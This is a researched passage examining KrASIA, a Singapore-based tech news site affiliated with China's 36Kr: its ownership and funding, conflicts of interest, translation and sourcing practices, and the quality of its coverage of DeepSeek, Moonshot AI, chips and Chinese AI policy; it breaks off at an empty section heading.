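# KrASIA and its reporting on Chinese and Asian AI

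## What KrASIA is, who owns it and who pays for it

KrASIA is an English-language news website about technology companies, startups and investment in China and the rest of Asia. It began in 2017 as an offshoot of 36Kr, a Beijing business and technology news company, and operates from Singapore at kr-asia.com. Part of its work is translating 36Kr's Chinese-language reporting into English.

According to its *About Us* page, KrASIA began with the aim of bringing good news coverage of China's technology scene to a global audience. It later widened its scope. On its own site, KrASIA says it covers the Asia-Pacific region, while Informa's *KrASIA*, a profile on the website of the trade event Asia Tech x Singapore, lists China, Southeast Asia and India. Its main offices are in Singapore, Beijing and Tokyo, and it has other writers around Southeast Asia. The *About Us* page doesn't name an editor,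 publisher or chief executive.

### 36Kr and its customers

36Kr launched its Chinese website in December 2010 to cover what it calls the "New Economy", meaning companies that grow through new technology or new business models. It prides itself on finding such companies early, and says it first reported on ByteDance, later the owner of TikTok, in January 2013. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2019. Dagang Feng, the chairman and chief executive, holds about 5.5% of the shares but 74.1% of the votes, because each of Feng's shares carries 100 votes.

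In its annual report for 2025, 36Kr reported revenue of RMB227.9 million (US$32.6 million), slightly less than the year before. Online advertising brought in RMB179.7 million, or 78.8%. Consulting, events and marketing services for companies added RMB33.2 million, and subscriptions sold to institutional investors added RMB15.1 million. Individual subscriptions earned RMB7.6 million in 2023 but nothing in 2025. Almost all of 36Kr's revenue therefore comes from organisations that want publicity or want to find companies to invest in, and very little comes from its readers. Its staffing fits this, with 127 people in sales at the end of 2025 and 98 on the content team, 42 of them writers.

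The company made a net profit of RMB11.4 million in 2025, after losses of RMB140.8 million in 2024 and RMB89.2 million in 2023. Operating expenses fell from RMB190.1 million to RMB121.5 million, and the 2024 loss had included RMB62.8 million on long-term investments. These changes, rather than sales, drove the recovery. The company is still vulnerable, with a single unnamed customer supplying 21% of its revenue in 2025. It also warns in its *Form 20-F/A*, the amended annual report from May 2026, that it has not met Nasdaq's minimum share price of one dollar and could lose its listing. That matters for anyone studying KrASIA, because 36Kr's filings as a listed company are the best public evidence of who owns KrASIA.

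Startups pay 36Kr for exposure and introductions to investors. Older companies, in fields such as retail and healthcare, buy advertising and advice on adopting new technology. Investment firms pay for industry reports, leads, and publicity for themselves and the companies they have backed. In 2025, 125 investment firms subscribed, down from 231 a year earlier. Regional governments in China buy advertising, events and consulting to attract investment and skilled people. A technology news site would normally cover nearly all of these customers.

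### From subsidiary to associate

None of the revenue above is KrASIA's. The reason lies in a change of ownership in 2019.

On 25 February 2019, 36Kr set up a company in Hong Kong, 36Kr Global Holding (HK) Limited, to hold its overseas business. 36Kr initially owned all of it. In May 2019, KrASIA's *Nikkei teams up with 36Kr in Asia tech news coverage* (2019) announced a content partnership with the Japanese publisher Nikkei and described KrASIA as 36Kr's "subsidiary", which was probably accurate at the time.

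It soon became inaccurate. In September 2019 36Kr signed an investment agreement with Lotus Walk Inc. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, dated 28 October 2019, 36Kr wrote that Lotus Walk had "agreed to subscribe 51%" of the Hong Kong company, so that the two could look for business overseas together. Subscribing for shares ordinarily means buying new ones from the company that issues them, so the money would have gone to the overseas business, not to 36Kr. In its annual report for 2025, 36Kr treats the deal as completed, writing that Lotus Walk subscribed its 51% in September 2019 and that 36Kr Global Holding has been an "associate" of 36Kr ever since. 36Kr also uses that word in its *Form F-3 Registration Statement* (2025), a draft filing for possible future sales of securities.

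36Kr treats 36Kr Global Holding as an associate, which in accounting is a company in which the investor has significant influence but neither control nor a majority stake. 36Kr therefore records only its share of the company's profit or loss, as a single line and with a delay of one quarter. If 36Kr Global Holding were a subsidiary, 36Kr would add all of its revenue and costs to its own. A subsidiary is a company that the investor controls, usually by holding more than half of the votes or by having the power to appoint most of the board.

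So the RMB227.9 million does not include KrASIA's income, and the 78.8% share of advertising cannot be applied to KrASIA. "Owned by 36Kr" is also too strong, because it implies control that 36Kr says it does not have in a filing with the US securities regulator. "Affiliated with 36Kr" is safer because it covers the part-ownership, the shared brand and the sharing of articles, and leaves open who controls KrASIA.

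KrASIA calls the 36Kr Global teams in Beijing and Tokyo its sister teams, and 36Kr Global's website lists 36Kr and KrASIA side by side as "our brands". A minority shareholder that supplies the name and much of the source material can have a good deal of influence without a majority of votes, so the accounting category is not evidence of editorial distance.

### What the filings leave open

36Kr's present stake is uncertain. If Lotus Walk took 51% in 2019 and 36Kr kept the rest, 36Kr had 49%, but later investors or transfers may have changed that. The company history in the 2025 annual report gives the 2019 percentage but no later one. The note on investments of this kind gives a total of RMB20.8 million at the end of 2025, with no separate figure for 36Kr Global. The May 2026 amendment, the most recent annual filing on 36Kr's *Annual Reports* page, replaced only the risk factors, the summary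 of the articles of association and the exhibits.

A larger gap concerns Lotus Walk. Both of 36Kr's accounts of the deal name the investor and give the purpose of the investment, but they don't give the price or identify the people behind Lotus Walk. A 51% holding would normally bring control. If Lotus Walk still has that holding, it has the most formal power over KrASIA's parent company, and its owners can't be identified from 36Kr's description. It could be a financial investor with no interest in the news or a company with business in the sectors KrASIA covers, but there is no good basis for guessing which.

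The link between 36Kr Global and KrASIA is firmer, though incomplete. 36Kr states in its annual report that the associate "operates kr-asia.com in Singapore" and a sister site in Japan. Feng certified that the report contains no untrue statements of material fact, so this is better evidence than a line on a marketing page. It establishes that 36Kr Global operates KrASIA, but not the complete chain of share ownership, because the statement does not name the Singapore company that employs KrASIA's staff or show whether 36Kr Global owns all of it.

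36Kr's accounts suggest that its overseas business is small, runs near break-even and has needed outside capital to get there, though this is a rough inference. By the end of 2025, 36Kr had put US$6.1 million into 36Kr Global Holding, up from US$6.0 million a year earlier. The annual report's breakdown by type of company places 36Kr Global Holding among the parent's direct and indirect subsidiaries outside the main Chinese operating business. That category had long-term investments of RMB9.7 million (about US$1.4 million) and a share of associates' losses of RMB0.7 million for 2025. Most or all of both figures probably relates to 36Kr Global. If so, and if 36Kr's stake is still 49%, the overseas business lost around RMB1.4 million (about US$200,000) in the year, and earlier losses would have used up most of the money 36Kr put in. These estimates cover the Japanese site and the consulting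 work as well as KrASIA.

It is not known how much of KrASIA's income comes from consulting, advertising or supplying articles to others, or whether 36Kr pays for any of its work. The note on dealings with related companies does not list 36Kr Global by name. It records RMB0.3 million paid in 2025 to another associate, Jijingzhiyu, for content production connected with overseas business, but does not show whether that firm has anything to do with KrASIA.

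### Selling services to the companies in the news

Alongside its news, KrASIA openly offers what it calls innovation consulting. This consists of startup scouting (finding young companies that suit a client), custom events, market reports, and "ecosystem tours", which introduce visitors to a local technology scene. It describes the buyers only as "a variety of partners".

36Kr Global has its headquarters in Beijing and teams in Southeast Asia, Japan, the Middle East and Germany. Its website offers to help companies build "brand credibility" and visibility through content creation, media outreach and event promotion. These services are aimed mostly at foreign companies that want to enter China, while another of its brands, 36Kr Chuhai, serves Chinese companies expanding abroad (*chuhai* means to go overseas). KrASIA appears on the same page, under a heading about brands that support "client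 success". The page doesn't offer KrASIA articles for money, but it presents the news outlet to potential customers as one of the things that will help them succeed.

The conflict of interest arises because a Chinese AI developer that wants customers in Southeast Asia is a natural subject for KrASIA's reporters and a natural client for its parent's consultants. A critical article could lose the business a contract, while a friendly one helps the client. There is a similar conflict when a corporation hires KrASIA to scout for startups, because the scouts need the goodwill of the founders whom the reporters are supposed to question. Even if nobody pays for a story, these conflicts can affect which subjects reporters choose and which questions they avoid, and a reader couldn't detect this from a single article.

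36Kr's filings show that these roles can overlap. In its 2019 prospectus, 36Kr disclosed that a lending subsidiary of Ant Financial, the Chinese payments group, had bought RMB1.0 million of advertising from it in 2018. Ant Financial was at the time a shareholder in the company that had set up 36Kr's business. In the same year, 36Kr earned RMB4.7 million in advertising from FMM Network Technology, whose board included 36Kr's founder, Chengcheng Liu. The annual report for 2025 lists "publishing articles about the customers" among the benefits of 36Kr's subscription package for investors, and lists advertorials (advertisements written as articles) among its advertising formats.

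These are 36Kr's arrangements, and there is no evidence that KrASIA sells the same package or that a client has ever shaped a KrASIA story. Trade publications in many countries fund themselves through events and sponsorship. But because KrASIA draws on 36Kr's reporting, a commercial relationship at 36Kr in Beijing could affect an English article even if nobody at KrASIA in Singapore knew of it.

A clear public rule on labelling paid articles would partly address the worry. 36Kr tells its investors that users must be able to "quickly distinguish objective content and advertisements", and that its writers choose their topics and do their research independently. These principles are sensible, but they apply to 36Kr's own platform, and 36Kr does not explain there what label a paid article carries or who enforces the distinction. KrASIA's *About Us* page has no equivalent. It lists one address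 for story leads and another for media and content partnerships, but does not set out when sponsored articles are labelled or how the newsroom is kept apart from the consultants. KrASIA may well have such a rule, internally or elsewhere. Until one is public, readers do not know when KrASIA considers a label necessary, so the lack of a label is weak evidence that nobody paid for an article.

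## How its articles are made and where they appear

KrASIA's own writers produce some of its articles. Others are English versions of articles that 36Kr first published in Chinese, or come from partner organisations, chiefly Nikkei Asia, Nikkei's English-language publication. KrASIA also carries company press releases. The note at the bottom of an article, if there is one, is a much better guide to where it came from than the name at the top, which is a poor guide.

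### Who did the reporting

KrASIA puts no special label on its own reporting. For example, an older interview with Eric Cheng, chief executive of the car-trading platform Carsome, appears on Stephanie Li's author page. The byline on such a piece presumably names the interviewer. KrASIA doesn't credit an editor alongside the writer, so readers can't tell who checked the piece.

KrASIA also draws on 36Kr for columns it compiles itself, such as "Deals in brief", a regular roundup of Asia-Pacific funding news. In an instalment that the startup-news index Parsers VC lists under 7 April 2026, KrASIA cites 36Kr for a funding round at Kitar, a secondhand e-commerce company.

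For an adapted article, 36Kr's reporters do the interviews and write the Chinese text, and someone at KrASIA or its sister teams turns it into English. KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment?"*, a 2025 article about a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, has the byline "36Kr English", whose author page describes the company rather than a person. KrASIA names the reporter, Deng Yongyi, only in the closing note, which explains that the article is translated and adapted from 36Kr.

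KrASIA's personal bylines can mislead. *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?* carries the byline "Written by Cheng Zi", but its closing note credits Zhou Xinyu and Wang Yuchan with writing it for 36Kr. According to the author page *Cheng Zi*, Cheng works in China with colleagues at 36Kr Global on English and Chinese coverage. Cheng probably translated or edited the piece, though KrASIA doesn't specify who did what. An earlier version of the author page also lists FinVolution press releases about deepfake detection, so the same byline can appear on 36Kr's journalism or a company's own announcement.

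KrASIA used to mark its adapted articles with the name "KrASIA Connection". The name appeared as the author on short items about Chinese funding rounds, and later moved to the closing note, as in the Kimi K2 article. It was still in the note to *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, which Parsers VC lists under 2 February 2026 and which also has Cheng's byline. About three months later, the note to the DeepSeek V4 article began with just "KrASIA". Three articles are too few to date the change exactly or show that KrASIA applied it everywhere. All three notes include the phrase "originally published by 36Kr", so anyone collecting adapted articles can search for that.

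The Chinese original is harder to find because the closing notes give the reporters' names in Roman letters and credit 36Kr as a whole, without the sub-brand or the Chinese headline. 36Kr publishes through several sub-brands, including the AI-focused WeChat account The Emergence of Intelligence (智能涌现) and Waves (暗涌), which covers investment.

With partner content, the other organisation does the reporting and original editing, and KrASIA chooses what to republish. The *Nikkei Asia* author page is labelled "Content Partner" and presents the articles as a selection from that publication. This is the clearest labelling of the three. Because KrASIA republishes partners' work, an article on its site about a Chinese company does not necessarily reflect 36Kr's reporting or its view of the company.

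### Formats

KrASIA sorts its longer articles into News, Features and Insights. News is mostly about an event, such as a product launch or a stock-market filing. Features tend to follow one company at length, and Insights pieces tend to examine a question about an industry or a technology. In one KrASIA listing, News items take two to six minutes to read, while a Feature on the 3D-printer maker Elegoo takes 17 and an Insights piece on the games industry takes nine. KrASIA applies the labels loosely, and the Kimi K2 article is classed as News although much of it analyses Moonshot's strategy.

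None of these three labels identifies the source. The DeepSeek V4 article, adapted from 36Kr, and a Nikkei Asia article on startups in China's second-tier cities are both labeled "Insights." The "Press Releases" label is more useful, because readers can at least tell from it that a company supplied the text.

A Pulse is much shorter, usually a couple of sentences under a headline, and gives the reader the least information to check. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms US rivals*, from 10 November 2025, has neither a byline nor a note of origin. In the text, Moonshot's model "reportedly" beats models from OpenAI and Anthropic on key benchmarks, but the headline omits "reportedly" and the item doesn't name the benchmarks. *Moonshot's ARR tops USD 100 million*, a Pulse from 31 March 2026 about annual recurring revenue, relies on "a person familiar with the matter" without making clear whether that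 person spoke to KrASIA, 36Kr or another outlet. A reader who wants to rely on a Pulse needs to find the longer report behind it.

### One article from Chinese to English

The DeepSeek V4 article shows what adaptation can change. V4 is a large language model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026. 36Kr's reporters asked developers, founders and investors for their opinions after roughly three days of use. The aggregator PulseAugur lists a Chinese article headlined 别急着All-in DeepSeek V4,先看看这10位从业者的真心话 (roughly, "Don't rush to go all-in on DeepSeek V4; first read what these ten people in the industry frankly think"). This is very probably the original of KrASIA's article, because the subject and format match closely. The comparison here is based on the headline, PulseAugur's short summary, and KrASIA's text and closing note, not on the full Chinese article.

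The most obvious difference is that the Chinese headline mentions ten people, while Cheng quotes five: Huang Dongxu of the database company PingCAP, Zhao Binqiang of the AI company 01.AI, Li Bojie of Pine AI, Song Chunyu of Lenovo and its investment arm, and Chen Weipeng of Loopit. If the match is right, the English version leaves out half of the interviewees. KrASIA notes that the interviews were "edited and consolidated for brevity and clarity", but doesn't mention the other five or make clear whether 36Kr or KrASIA did the editing.

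The headline changed too, from a Chinese warning against committing to the model too quickly to a neutral English question about its strengths and limits. The English version includes the words "in China" to tell foreign readers where the speakers are. It is milder, but KrASIA kept the criticism in the article, where a whole part covers V4's shortcomings. Li complains of made-up answers and unreliable tool calling (the model's use of outside software). Chen finds that V4 trails the best foreign models on long, complex tasks, and Song regrets that it has no version that handles images and audio as well as text.

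The English version may have lost a criticism of V4's factual knowledge. PulseAugur's unsigned summary says that V4 gives up some accuracy and factual knowledge. The complaint about made-up answers covers accuracy, but in the English version Li is fairly favourable about knowledge, saying that V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, has roughly caught up with the tier just below the leading models. Perhaps one of the missing five was harsher, or perhaps the summary is a bad one, but only the full Chinese text would settle it.

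KrASIA almost certainly added the US dollar conversions, such as "RMB 1 (USD 0.15)", because Chinese readers wouldn't need them. It may also have added some of the plain explanations of technical terms, but 36Kr writes for investors as well as engineers, so it could have included them itself.

The V4 article leaves out some context that would have helped a foreign reader. In it, Zhao praises V4 and then describes building the software around such a model as "01.AI's key strength". KrASIA had reported the year before, in its Kimi K2 article, that 01.AI no longer developed foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and concentrated on applying AI for customers. A company in that position gains from a cheap, capable model that someone else has paid to train. That is a reason to discount Zhao's praise a little, though it doesn't make Zhao wrong about V4.

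The English version probably appeared a few days to a few weeks after the original. Cheng writes that the model was released "last month", and KrASIA's *China* page shows the article next to a roundup of events from 26 April to 2 May, which together suggest publication in May 2026. The delay matters a little because the subject moves fast and the opinions were first impressions.

KrASIA doesn't say whether its translators start from a machine draft. In the Kimi K2 article, a paragraph about Moonshot's reputation abroad and its "punk aesthetic" appears twice in a row, the second time with a dash replaced and the sentence slightly reworded. It looks as if an editor revised the paragraph and forgot to delete the old one. This suggests that someone edited the English line by line, but they could have been polishing a machine translation.

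36Kr also has English pages at eu.36kr.com, separate from KrASIA. It is not established whether these are machine translations. 36Kr tells investors that it uses generative AI throughout its content operation, for example in image generation, video creation, script editing and data collection. Those examples don't include translation, but the list isn't meant to be complete. Readers can compare these pages with KrASIA's English versions, but the Chinese original is the text to rely on when the exact wording matters.

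### What can go missing in Beijing

An adapted article can also lose information before it reaches KrASIA, because 36Kr may select and edit what outside providers supply. 36Kr has worked with more than 2,262 such providers, and their material is part of the 165,452 pieces of content it published in 2025. That total is about 450 pieces a day, far too many for 36Kr's 42 writers to have produced as full articles.

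36Kr screens all of this. An automated system first checks each piece against a list of keywords, which 36Kr updates to reflect the latest regulations in China, and flags anything suspicious for an editor. Editors then review every in-house and third-party article by hand and cross-check one another's work. They also oversee the "opinions voiced" in articles before publication. 36Kr trains them regularly on compliance and occasionally brings in outside consultants who know the Chinese rules. After publication, automated monitoring runs around the clock to find material to remove.

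The rules behind this screening are broad. Chinese internet companies may not publish material that breaks Chinese law or damages the public interest or the country's "national dignity". The ban also covers obscenity, violence, superstition, fraud, defamation, and anything the authorities consider "socially destabilizing" or a leak of state secrets. Companies also need official permission to publish some news, including news about national security. 36Kr warns investors that it can't always tell in advance which content would make it liable. That uncertainty gives it good reason to leave out more than the law requires.

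36Kr also has reason to be careful because it has no internet news information licence. Regulations in force since June 2017 require one for providing news online, and 36Kr acknowledges that its market updates, interviews and industry reports may count as news. It can't currently get a licence because applicants need a state-owned shareholder. The regulations also bar private capital from gathering and editing internet news at all. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could fine 36Kr between RMB10,000 and RMB30,000 and order it to stop the operations concerned, and 36Kr could face prosecution if its conduct amounts to a crime. The fine would hardly matter to a company of its size, but a suspension would reduce its advertising income.

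When 36Kr filed its annual report for 2025, it had received no warning or material penalty for lacking the licence. But the regulator has ordered other companies without one to suspend their content temporarily. 36Kr therefore publishes partly because the authorities tolerate it, and its editors very likely take that into account at times.

This suggests that an adapted KrASIA article can inherit an omission made in Beijing. If a 36Kr reporter avoids a sensitive point, or an editor removes it, the translator starts from a text without it, and the English version gives no sign of the gap. For AI coverage, the risk is probably greatest in stories that touch national security, such as military uses of a model or a company's dealings with the state. It is much smaller for an article on what a model costs to run. This is an inference, because 36Kr's description of its screening includes no example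 of an article that it blocked or altered.

The filing describes 36Kr's own platform, so it is not evidence that KrASIA uses the same keyword filter on its original reporting, or that editors in Beijing approve articles written in Singapore. KrASIA could also restore what a Chinese version left out. But some of its staff, including Cheng, work in China and may have to consider Chinese law whatever KrASIA's own rules are. Determining whether this affects what they write would require separate evidence, such as an account from a former employee or a comparison of KrASIA's original articles with other outlets' coverage of the same sensitive events.

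### Where the articles go next

KrASIA's articles also appear outside its own site. According to KrASIA's announcement of the 22 May 2019 partnership, Nikkei would carry Japanese versions of 36Kr's startup reporting in its online edition and in Nikkei Telecom, a business database. KrASIA's English articles would go to *Nikkei Asian Review*, since renamed *Nikkei Asia*, and to scoutAsia, a data and news service Nikkei had developed with the Financial Times. The two companies hoped to organise events together. Nikkei Asia said the partnership was meant to improve coverage of startups and technology in China and across Asia. Feng, 36Kr's chief executive, also wanted to raise "worldwide awareness of Chinese companies".

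At least part of the partnership still seems to be running. 36Kr Global writes on its website, in the present tense, that Nikkei's publications distribute the work of 36Kr Japan, the Japanese news site it set up with the Nikkei group in 2018. On the undated *Nikkei Asia* author page, KrASIA calls the partnership "ongoing" and offers Nikkei's articles to its own readers. Neither page shows whether *Nikkei Asia* still publishes KrASIA's English articles, as the 2019 agreement provided.

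36Kr Global says KrASIA's articles also appear on the Bloomberg Terminal, a data and news service for traders and investors, and on Dow Jones Factiva, a news database popular with researchers and companies. Both services reach people who make financial decisions, but neither Bloomberg nor Dow Jones vouches for an article by distributing it. Syndication can also make one report look like several. A claim that 36Kr publishes in Chinese may appear in English on KrASIA and Factiva and in Japanese through Nikkei, and all of these versions may be based on the same interview. The closing note lets readers trace them back, but 36Kr Global doesn't specify whether the note stays attached when an article is distributed outside KrASIA's site.

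## What it reports about AI companies, chips and policy

KrASIA covers AI mainly as business news. Its articles deal with what a model costs to run, how it sells and who is investing in its developer, and they tend to discuss government policy when it affects a deal or the supply of chips. It covers the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in this way. Both release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds), run the model on their own computers and modify it. KrASIA usually calls these models "open-source", although a developer can publish the parameters and still keep its training data private.

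KrASIA's Pulses show a day and month but no year, so the years given for them here are inferred from the events they cover.

### DeepSeek and the Waves interviews

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks to journalists. In a January 2025 article, which appears on Fidelity's website as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Reuters mentioned only two interviews with him. Both were with Waves, 36Kr's investment sub-brand.

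The first was *The Madness of High-Flyer* by Lily Yu (于丽丽), from May 2023, when DeepSeek was new. Yu reported that High-Flyer had put RMB1 billion into a computer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, when no more than five companies in China were thought to have over 10,000 such processors. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human, and that it would do research and leave applications to others. He had talked to venture capitalists but found that many wanted a product to sell and a way to cash out.

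By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had started a price war in China with its V2 model. It charged RMB1 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), which Waves put at a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this still left a small profit. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. Liang said its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

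ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an annotated English translation of the second interview in late 2024 as *Deepseek*, shortly before DeepSeek's R1 model made Liang famous. Journalists then wanted quotations from him. Fortune (2025) quoted a line from the first interview, in which Liang compares buying chips to buying a piano, and credited 36Kr. Reuters quoted the second interview, but in different words from ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk has Liang saying that open source gives a company "cultural attraction". Reuters used "soft power", a term from international politics that makes the remark sound more like a comment on China's standing in the world.

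There is no known KrASIA version of either interview, though one may exist, since older articles can be hard to find. If KrASIA never translated them, it missed an obvious opportunity, because it regularly adapts 36Kr's articles and these interviews were the best source on DeepSeek available.

KrASIA's main article on the R1 shock, *DeepSeek's R1 sparks global AI upheaval with low-cost brilliance*, doesn't use them either. The News piece, from the end of January 2025, has the "KrASIA Connection" byline but no note crediting 36Kr, and it relies heavily on Bloomberg, the *South China Morning Post* and The Information. KrASIA reports that large US technology companies lost nearly USD 1 trillion in market value on 27 January, with Nvidia alone losing USD 589 billion. It says R1 "reportedly" cost less than USD 6 million to train. The line under the headline makes a stronger claim, that R1 proves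 expensive hardware isn't the only way to make progress in AI. KrASIA includes Nvidia's reply that running such models also takes a lot of its chips. The article doesn't mention Liang or High-Flyer's stock of 10,000 chips, which would have helped readers judge how cheap the whole effort was.

KrASIA later used Pulses to follow DeepSeek's plans, with mixed results:

- In *DeepSeek targets OpenAI with new agent tech*, from 4 September 2025, KrASIA wrote that DeepSeek would launch a model for agents (AI that carries out tasks with little supervision) by the end of the year. It gave no source. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December and promoted it for agents, so this was about right.
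- In *DeepSeek outlines new AI training method*, from 5 January 2026, KrASIA described a research paper that Liang had co-written, and added that a model called R2 was "expected to launch around February". It didn't say who expected this. DeepSeek's next major release was V4, in late April.
- In *DeepSeek eyes AI agents, search*, from 29 January 2026, KrASIA cited media reports about job advertisements. These are decent evidence that DeepSeek was hiring people to work on search, and weaker evidence that it would launch a search engine.

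DeepSeek's funding situation changed after the Waves interviews. In a Pulse from 26 May 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly seeks RMB 70 billion* (about USD 10 billion), KrASIA wrote that the company was close to completing a funding round that valued it at about USD 45 billion. The round closed in June and raised USD 7 billion, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026), so KrASIA was right about the round but its figure for the amount was too high. By late July DeepSeek had suspended a further round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of comments made to investors. Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript behind those reports.

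### Moonshot and its recurring revenue

KrASIA's article on Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, is the most detailed of its Moonshot pieces discussed here. It lists K2 at USD 0.56 per million input tokens and USD 2.24 per million output tokens, against USD 3 and USD 15 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It calls K2 more than 75% cheaper, which is correct and slightly conservative. It also mentions that K2 could be wordy and that Claude wrote better code. The sourcing is weaker. An unnamed "industry expert" praises one of Moonshot's design choices, and KrASIA cites "independent tests" of K2's running costs without naming the tester.

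The same article briefly covers Moonshot's rivals. Kimi had advertised heavily to compete for users with ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, but had struggled to keep up. Zhipu AI was concentrating on businesses and government, while MiniMax was working on models that handle several kinds of media. The overview is useful for newcomers, but it gives each of the smaller companies a sentence at most.

KrASIA's Pulses on Moonshot are mostly about fundraising. *Moonshot AI nears new funding* (24 November 2025) reported talks at a valuation of about USD 4 billion, and Moonshot's denial that it had given investors a date for going public. *Moonshot AI targets USD 1 billion round* (16 March 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the valuation had reached USD 18 billion. Both reports proved fairly accurate. Moonshot closed the first round at a valuation of USD 4.3 billion. Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker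 Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* reported that by May it had raised about USD 2 billion at a valuation of more than USD 20 billion.

In a Pulse from 31 March 2026, KrASIA wrote that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed USD 100 million in early March. ARR is a projection that a company makes by scaling its recent revenue, often from one month, up to a full year. An ARR of USD 100 million therefore means around USD 8.3 million a month, and a company can reach it without ever having earned USD 100 million.

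KrASIA cited one unnamed source for its report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, but it was probably repeating a Chinese report. The day before, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) had credited the same figure, and the same details about customers paying in advance for computing capacity, to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The Chinese business publication LatePost also presents the figure as its own earlier reporting in *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (September 2026). The outlets could have confirmed the figure separately, or the same person could have spoken to more than one reporter.

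Later reports fit the March figure. Bloomberg put ARR above USD 200 million in April. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), which appears to be another Bloomberg story carried by *ChinaTechNews*, gives USD 300 million for June. KrASIA followed in late July with *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*, a News article adapted with permission from the Chinese outlet IPO Zaozhidao. It put ARR above USD 300 million and said more than 70% of revenue came from sales through Moonshot's API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

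That last detail matters because, as LatePost explains, companies use "ARR" to mean two things. The older meaning, annual recurring revenue, covers income such as software subscriptions, which customers tend to renew. The other, annual run rate, can include everything a company sells, even one-off projects. API customers usually pay for what they use and can switch to another model quickly. If Moonshot's USD 300 million came from subscriptions alone, and API sales made up over 70% of the total, its overall revenue would have been running at more than USD 1 billion a year by June. That seems too high, so the figure is very probably a run rate, and calling it "recurring" overstates how secure the revenue is.

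ARR can differ greatly from reported revenue, as it does at Zhipu and MiniMax. LatePost reports that Zhipu had revenue of RMB 954 million (about USD 140 million) in the first half of 2026 and an ARR of USD 1.6 billion in August. MiniMax had revenue of USD 117 million in the same half-year and an ARR above USD 800 million in August. Rapid growth over the summer could account for much of the gap, but it's hard to tell how much because neither company had clearly explained which meaning of ARR it was using.

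Moonshot's accounts could confirm or refute the report, but the company applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), so they aren't public. In September, Asia Tech Review still knew of no financial figure for Moonshot except its ARR. The research firm Sacra, in *Moonshot AI*, estimates that annualised revenue reached USD 1 billion in August, after the launch of Kimi K3, but this isn't a company figure. KrASIA's March Pulse was therefore plausible and probably accurate, but nobody outside the company and its investors has been able to check it.

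Some Pulses only announce products. *Moonshot AI launches agent platform* (15 June 2026) describes a desktop application that can coordinate up to 300 agents and a coding model that uses 30% fewer tokens when reasoning. The numbers presumably came from Moonshot. KrASIA doesn't say which model or tasks the 30% refers to, so the figure means little by itself.

### Chips

In its DeepSeek coverage, KrASIA treats chips mainly as a question of supply. Its January 2025 article on R1 explains that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which had been legal to export to China, and suggests that US controls weren't "airtight". This is fair if it means the rules were too loose, but buying a legal chip isn't evasion. KrASIA also wrongly writes that the H800 was approved for sale in China "until late last year", which would mean late 2024. The US extended its controls to the chip in October 2023.

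A later News article, from around the end of May 2025, is headlined "US wins if DeepSeek runs on American AI chips, Nvidia CEO says". In the summary on its DeepSeek listing, KrASIA adds that export controls would cost Nvidia USD 8 billion in one quarter in sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier controls. The attribution in the headline matters because Nvidia's chief executive has an obvious interest in selling to China. The strongest counterargument is that American chips also help Chinese developers compete with American developers.

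*DeepSeek launches V4 AI models*, a KrASIA Pulse from 29 April 2026, reported that V4 had "support from Huawei and other chipmakers" and that DeepSeek was still short of computing power. Fortune had covered the launch five days earlier in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), and its headline also mentioned Huawei's support. "Support" here normally means that a chipmaker has adapted its software so that the model runs well on its processors. It doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, or whether Huawei can make enough of them. The Pulse therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek no longer needed Nvidia, though a reader could easily take it that way. Three months later, Chinese media reported that Liang had talked to investors about relying on Nvidia's chips, although this came from the meeting whose transcript Bloomberg hadn't verified.

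### Government policy

KrASIA's clearest item on Chinese AI policy is *China to review Meta's Manus deal*, a Pulse from 13 January 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce had announced that it would review Meta's agreed USD 2.5 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. KrASIA took the announcement from the ministry, but relied on unnamed "sources" for the explanation that Beijing wanted to protect its AI technology from the US. It didn't mention which Chinese law applied to a company that had already left China, or how Singapore's government saw the matter. It's a pity that KrASIA left out the government's view, since it is based in Singapore and well placed to ask.

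KrASIA also mentions policy in its articles on deals, but explains little of it. Its July 2026 article on Moonshot lists China's National AI Industry Investment Fund among the reported lead investors, but doesn't discuss what a state fund might want from the company. The article also reports that Moonshot was dismantling its "variable interest entity", an arrangement in which foreign investors own an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts rather than ownership. KrASIA calls this structure a potential obstacle to a Hong Kong listing but doesn't explain why, which a foreign investor would want to know.

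These examples are too few to show how much KrASIA has published on China's rules for AI services or on what Southeast Asian governments are doing about AI. KrASIA may well have articles on both subjects, but a review of one acquisition is a poor substitute for coverage of either.

### What fills the listings

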